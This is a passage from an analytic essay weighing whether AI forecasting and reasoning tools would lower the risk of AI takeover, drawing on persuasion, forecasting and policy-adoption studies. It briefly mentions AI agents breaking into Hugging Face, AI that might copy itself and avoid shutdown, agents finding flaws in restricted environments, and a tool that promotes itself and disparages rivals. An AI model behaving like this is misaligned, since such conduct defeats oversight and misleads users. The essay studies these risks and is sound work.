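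Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of its examples is the 5% chance they gave, in the summer of 2026, to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year. Some experts think these errors are really a single mistake, because AI's abilities tend to advance together, and expect forecasts to be normally accurate in future. Others suspect that the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters start from how often similar things happened before and adjust a little, whereas the people who did best on AI trusted a big idea, that performance improves predictably with scale.

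These two findings make AI forecasters' predictions about AI hard to correct. A user who learned from measles to distrust steep curves would underestimate AI progress even more, and one who learned from AI progress to trust them would be badly wrong about measles. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because the forecaster then raises all its AI estimates without working out what rapid progress would imply.

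Decision makers also want to know what would happen if they acted differently. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts thought the systems had probably improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose a company's safeguards are failing in 20% of years, and it pauses development in 75% of those years and 5% of the others. A pause halves the chance of a serious accident, from 40% to 20% when safeguards are failing and from 4% to 2% when they are not. Serious accidents will occur in about 16% of years with a pause and 6% of years without one, because most pauses happen when safeguards are failing. A forecaster who correctly reported those figures would make pausing look dangerous,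 although it halves the risk in every year.

An AI forecaster could avoid this by asking separately about good and bad years. Ten such yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, but an AI system would only need more computing power. At least one company does something similar, but no study shows how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to find out with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change only one thing and see the effect.

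There is even less evidence about forecasts several years ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and good AI forecasters are too new to have a long record. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the start-up Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over longer periods. Leaders deciding whether to build a superintelligent system would be asking a question that is conditional, long-range and about AI, and there is evidence of weakness in all three areas.

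### What conversation with AI does to people's beliefs

People can consult an accurate tool and still believe the wrong thing, but tools can also improve their judgment. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, reports that an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate in an experiment with 991 participants. The experiment, described in *AI-Augmented Predictions* by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, tested two versions of the assistant. Forecasts improved both with the version instructed to reason like a superforecaster and with one designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. Perhaps any well-informed second opinion improves an ordinary person's forecast. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about how much a better tool would help people who already have good advisers.

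Conversation with AI can also weaken strongly held beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a model instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and stayed lower for at least two months, which suggests that people don't always ignore evidence against their own side. But the model argued for the truth because the experimenters told it to, and later experiments have shown that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

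*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI and skilled people are in four preregistered experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The table gives the change in agreement compared with people who chatted with an AI about something neutral.

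| Who argued for the position | Change in agreement (points) | How many points further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than expert debaters. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at each point in their old conversations, but AI still moved people 4.1 points further than they did. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as canvassers from a firm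 that had spent seven years fundraising for it.

The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well.

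Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly vary how truthful the AI was, so these results don't prove that a lying AI would persuade as well as an honest one. But they cast some doubt on Finnveden's hope that AI will be better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods, which he supported with a test of older models.

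The effects also fade. When the team followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. A single conversation therefore does little lasting good or harm, but tools that people consult every day could matter much more. Most participants in these studies also had little reason to check what they read. An executive who faces a large decision and has staff to check claims might be harder to mislead, but we can't tell from studies of paid volunteers.

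The design of a tool can affect whether its users think for themselves. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which people either examined the AI's suggestions critically or passively handed over the task, depending on whether the system was a structured "copilot" or a general chatbot. If design has this effect, an assistant that shows its sources and first asks for the user's own estimate might protect people better than one that delivers many claims quickly.

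### Disagreement about AI risk itself

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, and paid them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion had done little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

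The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 short-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Their records therefore give a leader no reason to prefer one group's estimate over the other's, even though one was eight times as high.

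The institute then tried a more focused method, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project with 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

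They had been looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The best one that would have an answer by 2030 was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point on average. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

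The two groups agreed far more about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come. That question is closer to ordinary forecasting, and a tool that predicted the pace of AI progress well could narrow the disagreement, but forecasters have so far predicted that pace badly.

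These results make it harder to rely on Finnveden's estimate that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk of AI takeover. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, who have the best known record of calibration. Leaders who adopted their views in 2023 would have seen hardly any reason to slow down, even if the worried participants were right about the risk. If the sceptics were right, there was little risk to halve. AI forecasters trained to match superforecasters' habits may reproduce this disagreement instead of resolving it.

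The study was small, and its participants had already committed to positions. It also took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Three years of events, or better methods for tracing which assumptions each estimate depends on, might settle a dispute that eight weeks of argument couldn't. At most, the experiment shows that well-informed people can still disagree widely after arguing in good faith.

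### What officials do with good evidence

Organisations often fail to use evidence even when nobody disputes it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed 30 American cities that had tested changes to their letters and other messages to residents in 73 randomised trials. The cities later adopted the tested change only 27% of the time. The officials can't have lacked access to the evidence, because they had asked for the trials, run them in their own cities and received the results.

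Stronger results didn't make adoption much more likely. The most important factor was whether the city had tested the change in a message it already sent. Cities adopted 67% of changes tested in existing messages, compared with 12% of those tested in messages created for the trial. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A city can easily improve a letter it already sends every year, but someone has to take responsibility for sending a new one.

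For makers of epistemic tools, this may mean that where a forecast appears matters more than how impressive it is. AI companies already review each model before release, and a forecast in the document reviewers have to read has a better chance of changing the decision than a more accurate one on a separate website. The comparison with city governments is imperfect. A city that ignores a better reminder letter loses only a little money, so the release of a dangerous model gets far more attention from the people in charge. Changing a release decision also meets more resistance, because the company could lose a market, which was not a risk for a city rewording a letter.

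*How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, reports more encouraging results from experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, the researchers offered mayors and other officials the results of policy studies. The officials were willing to pay for the results, valued larger studies more highly, and changed their beliefs when they learned the findings. In the other, the researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that sending taxpayers reminder letters is cheap and effective. These mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters than those of other mayors.

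So about one mayor in ten acted because of the information. That is a large effect for a short briefing, and it shows that some government failures are epistemic bottlenecks. But the conditions were very favourable. The policy was simple and cheap, it raised revenue, mayors could adopt it alone, and no rival gained if they did.

The two studies are compatible. Mayors who had never heard of a policy sometimes adopted it when they learned that it worked, while city officials who already knew that a policy worked were not much more likely to adopt it when the evidence was stronger. This suggests that tools would help most by giving decision makers facts they don't have at all, and less by refining what they already partly know. ControlAI's briefings provide such new facts, as would an AI forecaster that warned a company of a danger nobody there had considered.

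In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff tested information about AI itself. They worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,300 US state legislators. Some messages told a story about AI, others offered expert information, and the researchers counted how many legislators followed the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories did as well as expert information. The study didn't measure votes, but the result suggests that getting a lawmaker's attention doesn't depend much on the quality of the evidence. A misleading story might well attract as much attention as a true one, just as false claims persuaded as well as accurate ones in the conversations with AI.

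None of these experiments involved an AI tool, and in all of them people could act without waiting for a competitor. They also don't show whether changing a policy reduces risk. Researchers can compare tax receipts in cities that did and didn't send a letter, but they can't compare the number of catastrophes in worlds that did and didn't delay a model. Evidence that a policy reduces risk has to come from intermediate results, such as the flaws that AI agents found in OpenAI's restricted environments in September, which the company then fixed.

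### Whether people want to know

Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the 2026 essay from Forethought, suggests thinking of good public understanding as the product of how much people try to see clearly and how well they can when they try. He expects AI to improve people's ability mainly through clerical work, such as tracing where a claim came from, checking it and collecting the best arguments for and against it, and less through new insights. But he thinks most of the task may be increasing effort, by getting more people to want accuracy more of the time.

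Suppose officials seriously try to get an accurate picture before 20% of their decisions and succeed half the time. They would understand 10% of their decisions well. A tool that raises their success rate to 80% would increase that share to 16%. Persuading them to try before half of their decisions, with no new tool, would increase it to 25%.

Sourbut calls the alternative "tribal cognition", in which people say and even believe things to maintain their alliances. He thinks people fall back on it when they feel threatened, and when the truth is so hard to find that looking for it isn't worth the effort. Fake content therefore does some of its harm without fooling anyone, because people correctly notice that they can't tell what is real and stop trying. Tools can also affect motivation, since people have more reason to look for the truth if checking a claim takes seconds instead of an afternoon.

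Veniamin Veselovsky, co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, because they move fast when they think they can make money. Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government and gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. These are the companies' own accounts, and they include no example of a forecast that changed what a government did.

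A hedge fund loses money when its beliefs are wrong, so its managers want to know the truth even when it is unwelcome. A politician whose party has taken a position may lose more by contradicting it than by being mistaken. An AI executive's incentives are somewhere in between. Underestimating a risk might lead to an accident like OpenAI's in July, but an executive who publicly accepts a high estimate may have to explain to investors why development is continuing.

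Demand also depends on whether people know what to do with a probability. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that the main challenge may be working out how to use forecasts rather than making them accurate. If a new model has a 12% chance of causing a serious incident within a year, a board can't use that figure to decide whether to release it unless it has already decided how much risk to accept and estimated what it would gain by waiting.

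Astral Codex Ten expects politicians to be hard to convince and expects an easier time with people who work on AI safety, many of whom already take forecasts seriously. They also influence AI policy and grants, so they are a sensible first audience. But they would mostly ask about AI progress and which policies reduce the risk, the questions on which forecasters have the weakest record.

The Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellows had 12 weeks to work on pilot projects. That is enough time to find out whether a tool can be built, but not whether it changes what a minister or an executive decides. A funder could test that with a trial like the one Hjort and colleagues ran, offering a working tool to a random half of the officials or safety teams who ask for it and comparing the two halves' decisions.

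## What extra effort on these tools would add

Suppose a trial showed that a forecasting tool changes what officials decide. A funder would still need to know how much its money had added, because a company might have sold the officials a similar tool a few months later. This counterfactual effect, the difference the work makes compared with what would have happened without it, could be small even if ignorance is the main danger and the tools work well. For the tools to deserve priority, the effect also has to be larger than what the same people could have achieved in another job.

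### How many people, and for what

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think about 30% of the people who work on existential risk should be speeding up useful AI applications now. They think it could easily make sense for over half the field to do this once such applications matter more. These shares cover applications of every kind, including automated alignment research, protection of AI models from theft and systems for spotting new pathogens, as well as epistemic tools such as fact-checkers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give no separate share for epistemic tools.

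They expect this work to achieve more than direct technical research in many cases, because AI will do a growing share of the world's thinking and a good application directs some of that thinking towards reducing risk. They also think many people can contribute at once, whereas people who go into politics compete for a few positions of influence.

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours made a more cautious recommendation. It wanted a few hundred "particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people" to work on AI tools for decision-making, but rated the area "sometimes recommended", below its top-priority problems. It calls the field immature, isn't sure which projects will be useful, and warns that some could do harm. There are few jobs, so many newcomers would have to start their own projects. 80,000 Hours adds that Forethought is more optimistic and that its own rating may be too low.

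*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in technical safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's 30 per cent would be about 330 of these 1,100 people, which is roughly comparable to the few hundred 80,000 Hours asks for. 80,000 Hours may want more people on epistemic and coordination tools than they do, since its few hundred don't include people automating alignment research and their 30 per cent does.

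The match is approximate. The count of 1,100 excludes the many people working on existential risk who deal with pandemics or nuclear weapons, and readers of the analysis thought it also missed many academics and Chinese institutes. The analysis estimated that the number of people in technical safety had been growing by 21% a year, which would bring it to about 730 by late 2026. It has no category for people who build epistemic tools, and 80,000 Hours says only that "a handful of projects" were building the kinds of tools it describes.

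Money for AI safety has grown much faster than 21% a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that 13 funders gave about $570 million in 2025 and will give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though many of the figures are best guesses and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, which committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August.

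The sums for epistemic tools are much smaller. Coefficient Giving once planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI for forecasting and reasoning, which would be about half of 1% of the 2026 total, and has since closed the fund that ran the call for proposals. The Future of Life Foundation's competition on disputed questions had about $200,000. In its announcement, *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (2026), the foundation estimated a 75% chance that a winner of the top prize would be offered further paid work, so it seems to be short of people to fund. According to Manifund, ILIAD, which funds basic alignment research, no longer advertises its call for projects to raise the standard of reasoning.

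The field is small, which may mean that easy gains remain, as 80,000 Hours believes, or that capable people looked at it and found little they could usefully do. Either way, money is probably not the main cost of expanding it. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is what most limits its impact, and that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. Building an epistemic tool therefore mainly takes people away from other work they would have done.

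### Work that companies would do anyway

AI companies want their models to reason well, and start-ups already sell forecasts to hedge funds, so a charity that builds a forecaster may just be building what a company would have built anyway.

80,000 Hours partly accepts this, but replies that companies can take a long time to build what is already possible. Scientists had proven the mRNA technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines by the mid-2000s, yet the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The example also shows that a product can follow quickly once people badly want it. But a warning tool that arrived a year into an AI crisis might be too late.

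Companies also neglect some products because few customers would pay for them. Traders will pay for forecasts of share prices, but 80,000 Hours sees much less commercial pressure to build systems that predict other things or help people reason about ethics. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think charitable effort could bring such applications forward by many months or even years, and popular ones by much less.

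Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, describe how the market could cancel out even a successful project. If a charity pays for a negotiation tool, a start-up planning the same product may turn to something else, leaving the world with the one tool it would have had anyway. They reply that the market may take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough to matter. Charities can also choose work that AI will be slow to automate, such as work that depends on human participants. Or they can use a successful early tool to show investors that a market exists, so that the market adds to their work instead of replacing it.

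General progress in AI could also make a tool obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer projects that produce benefits soon. They also prefer collecting good data to building software around one model, because the next model can still use the data.

Forecasting shows how strong the objection has become. Liang built his winning Metaculus Cup entry in less than a month of full-time work. A company could presumably build a similar system nearly as fast, so a charity that funded one would save the company about a month. But even a month's work is too much for a company that expects no sales, and there may be hardly any paying customers for forecasts on the questions that matter most for AI risk.

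### Speeding up AI and helping the wrong people

Work on epistemic tools could also increase risk from AI. 80,000 Hours worries that systems that forecast very well might also plan very well, which would make them more able to disempower people. A commenter on Forethought's work argued more broadly that research is largely working out what is true, so an AI that reasons better in general will also be better at AI research. But he doubted that every gain in reasoning has to bring an equal gain in dangerous abilities.

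80,000 Hours replies that a few small projects add very little to the billions companies already invest. It also advises people to choose safer applications, such as fact-checking rather than strategic planning or persuasion. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say that a negotiation tool can affect the pace of AI only indirectly. It might attract investors to the industry, which would speed AI up, or draw talented engineers away from more central work, which would slow it down. They expect the net effect to be very small. If an application could speed AI up noticeably, they would weigh the benefit of having it earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later.

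These replies are strongest for modest tools. A fact-checker is unlikely to bring forward superintelligence, but it is also unlikely to establish whether a company's next model is safe. Giving the advice that would do most to prevent a takeover requires good strategic judgement, which AI developers very much want their models to have.

The tools could also help a small group gain power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours thinks truly malicious people are uncommon and most harmful decisions come from misunderstandings or failures to find a better solution. This is close to the claim that most catastrophes would be unforced errors, and it has the same weakness, because a coup needs only one group that wants power and has better tools than its opponents. 80,000 Hours also expects the most powerful people to get better technology by default. Forethought adds that this advantage could grow, because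 a group that understands events better than its rivals could use that understanding to gain money or political influence and stay ahead.

80,000 Hours proposes reducing this danger by making the tools widely available and helping key institutions use them. That conflicts with a proposal to avoid the other danger by building slow, expensive systems for people who work on AI safety and not publicising them. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to copy a method, but it also means that only a few people have a powerful tool. Similarly, Finnveden's essay for Forethought argues that AI companies should take an interest in epistemic tools early, partly because their access to the best models will let them develop the tools fastest. But those companies are also among the groups that could most easily misuse an advantage.

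### When building becomes the easy part

The market objection and the case for early work both change if AI does most of the building, as Forethought argued in 2026. It says the main obstacle to epistemic tools two years earlier was the quality of the underlying models. By 2026, models were good enough for many useful tools, and the main obstacle was that nobody had put in the effort to develop them. Automated development would remove that obstacle too for anyone with enough computing power.

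Forethought expects the remaining obstacles to be computing power, adoption and ground truth, meaning a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. A coding tool improves quickly because a program either works or doesn't, but there is no such check on whether an explanation makes a hard idea clearer or only feels as if it does. Developers can rely on human judgement instead, but people's time becomes a larger share of the cost as AI makes everything else cheaper.

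Forethought applies the argument to three kinds of tool:

| Tool | What Forethought expects to be difficult | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Not much, because forecasters can build a public record and investors are probably interested already | Prepare data, including models trained only on text from before a fixed date |
| Tracking misinformation | Deciding which tool deserves trust, since a bad tool that wins trust early may be hard to replace | Start early, and build systems that outsiders can audit |
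| Automating conceptual research, such as philosophy | Telling a true answer from a satisfying one | Study training methods that should lead to true answers, and how they could fail |

The first row suggests that forecasting, the most developed kind of epistemic tool, may gain least from extra effort. The second row shows how automation could make things worse. Building a good misinformation tracker now takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. If automation means that it mainly takes computing power, a government that wants to spread propaganda could build a convincing tracker just as easily.

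A mediocre early tool could also keep its users by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals, because that helps its maker's sales. Early adoption could therefore do harm, but Forethought doubts that delay would be safer, because some tool will get the early advantage anyway. It worries that the people most concerned about misplaced trust might hold back and leave that advantage to others.

A tool without a reliable check on its answers might also become very good at the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Forethought gives the example of people deciding, on bad advice, to hand over much of the future to digital minds that are not conscious. The opposite mistake might lead them to mistreat digital minds that are conscious.

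If Forethought is right, the few hundred people 80,000 Hours wants should not all be engineers. Some could lobby for computing power, and others could collect data that takes time to gather, such as recordings of researchers' discussions or people's judgements about which past decisions were wise. AI can speed up programming more easily than it can speed up the recording of a year's conversations. Small organisations with good incentives but little money could test other people's tools and publish the results.

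This also partly answers the objection that companies will build the tools anyway, because a company can build a tool without giving people good reasons to trust it. But adoption depends on the users. American cities adopted only about a quarter of the changes they had tested in their own trials, and AI won't necessarily make officials quicker to act on what they learn. Forethought's argument moves the difficulty from engineering to persuasion, which outsiders may find harder to speed up.

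### Fields where quick feedback is scarce

Wei Dai doubts that better tools will arrive where leaders most need them. In a comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that AI lags in philosophy and long-term strategy because data and feedback are scarce in those areas.

A critic of Forethought who made the same point said he could not give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field, ask it to think hard about whether the conclusions were reasonable, and rely on the answer. He thought models were improving at this imperceptibly, if at all. The recent gains in forecasting fit his account, because forecasts of events a few months away can soon be checked against what happened.

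If Dai is right, AI will make new technologies arrive faster without making people much better at deciding what to do with them. He also worries that a remedy that makes AI more capable in general might succeed before researchers have aligned the AI.

Others are more hopeful. One commenter expects models' general reasoning to improve because several groups are trying to teach them to check their own thinking. Another thinks businesses will demand correct systems more than pleasant ones, and so will pay for some of this work. That would help where a business can tell an answer is wrong, but a wrong answer about philosophy may never cost it money.

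In a discussion of Forethought's argument, another critic thought that listing promising projects could mislead people. A company leader might read that people are working on AI's reasoning, conclude that the problem is under control, and push ahead. A defender of the argument replied that he was aiming for improvements that would help without guaranteeing success, and that people don't usually mistake a list of partial remedies for a complete solution. The critic answered that they might when the problem is unfamiliar.

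### Whether institutions can change in time

Even an excellent tool needs time to change an organisation. One participant in a discussion of Yudkowsky's pessimism said the critical question is how long we will have between when AI can dramatically improve institutions and when it threatens everyone's survival. He found it hard to imagine large institutions changing in less than about three years, even with AI's help. If the gap is shorter than that, he said, making humanity more competent is not a workable route to safety.

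The three years are a guess, but governments can be slow. ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024, and two years later it had a bill that the government opposed. A minister would have to trust a new forecasting service, and the department would have to use it routinely, before it affected any decision. Faster AI development would shorten the time needed to build the tool, but it would also leave officials less time to learn to use it before the danger arrived.

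The objection is weaker for decisions that a few people make. OpenAI changed its training plans within weeks of learning what its agents had done to Hugging Face. A tool for the safety staff and executives of a handful of companies might have an effect within months, because they could act on a warning without first reforming an institution. Dai's objection still applies to such a tool, since much of what those people need to know is strategic.

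People can also start before the gap opens by getting institutions used to existing tools. Forethought supports this even if the early versions aren't very good, because users become familiar with them and developers learn from the users. A ministry that has spent two years comparing AI forecasts with what happened could switch to a better forecaster much faster than a ministry that has never used AI forecasts.

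### A comparison with invented numbers

To choose between epistemic tools and other work, a funder has to combine several of these judgements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of AI takeover is 20% and that true beliefs among the people concerned would halve it (roughly Finnveden's estimate), a cut of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that companies or other funders would have achieved half of the tools' effect anyway. If a team of 50 people were certain to produce those beliefs in time by building tools, it would cut the risk by 5 points. If the team had a 1% chance, it would cut the risk by 0.05 points on average.

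Suppose the same 50 people could cut the risk by 0.1 points through alignment research. Tools are the better choice if p × 10 × 0.5 is more than 0.1, or p is above 2%, where p is the team's chance of producing true beliefs in time. If true beliefs would cut the risk by only 2 points, the threshold rises to 10%.

| Change to the starting numbers | Who might argue for it | Chance of success that tools need |
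|---|---|---|
| None | People who accept Finnveden's estimate | 2% |
| True beliefs cut the risk by 2 points instead of 10 | People who think incentives or lack of enforcement would keep the race going | 10% |
| Only a tenth of the effect is counterfactual | People who expect companies to build the tools anyway | 10% |
| Alignment research cuts the risk by 0.5 points | People who see technical alignment as the main constraint | 10% |
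| Work on the tools also adds 0.05 points of risk, whether or not it succeeds | People who fear faster AI progress or misuse | 3% |
| True beliefs cut the risk by 2 points, and only a tenth of the effect is counterfactual | People who hold both of those views | 50% |

Someone who thinks 5% is a fair estimate of the team's chance could still reject the tools by disputing any one of the first three inputs. If they accept all the starting numbers, they should build the tools even if the team's chance is only 3%. Doubts about several inputs multiply, so a person with two moderate objections can reasonably be far more sceptical than a person with one.

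The objections about feedback, adoption and time all concern the chance of success. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the tools can answer the strategic questions reliably, a 20% chance that the right people then use and trust them, and a 40% chance that all this happens early enough. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4.8%, which is above the 2% threshold but below 10%. Dai might put the first probability at 10%, which would make the overall chance 0.8%. Someone who thinks institutions can't change within three years might instead put the last at 5%, which would make the overall chance 0.6%. In either case, alignment research would deserve priority even on Finnveden's estimate of the value of true beliefs.

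The comparison changes if the alternative to tools is explaining the danger to lawmakers and executives in person. Briefings and tools both aim to produce true beliefs, so the value of those beliefs doesn't affect the choice between them. If half the effect of each would not have happened otherwise, the funder only has to compare their chances of producing true beliefs in time. Someone who doubts that leaders would slow down has equal reason to doubt the value of both.

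The starting numbers probably favour tools a little, because some of the 10 points may come from other advantages of a well-informed world. But the calculation leaves out partial success, such as one company's leaders understanding the danger better. The figure for alignment research is also disputable. At 0.1 points for every 50 people, all 600 technical researchers would cut the risk by only 1.2 points, which is very little if technical alignment is the main constraint.

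The thresholds apply to one team, and later teams will probably add less. Suppose the first 50 people have a 5% chance of success, a second 50 would raise it by 3 points, and a third 50 by 1 point. If the threshold is 2%, the first 100 people should build tools and the next 50 should do alignment research. If the threshold is 10%, nobody should build tools. How fast the returns fall therefore matters as much as whether the first project is worthwhile, and someone can want many more people working on epistemic tools than there are today without wanting 30% of the field to build them.
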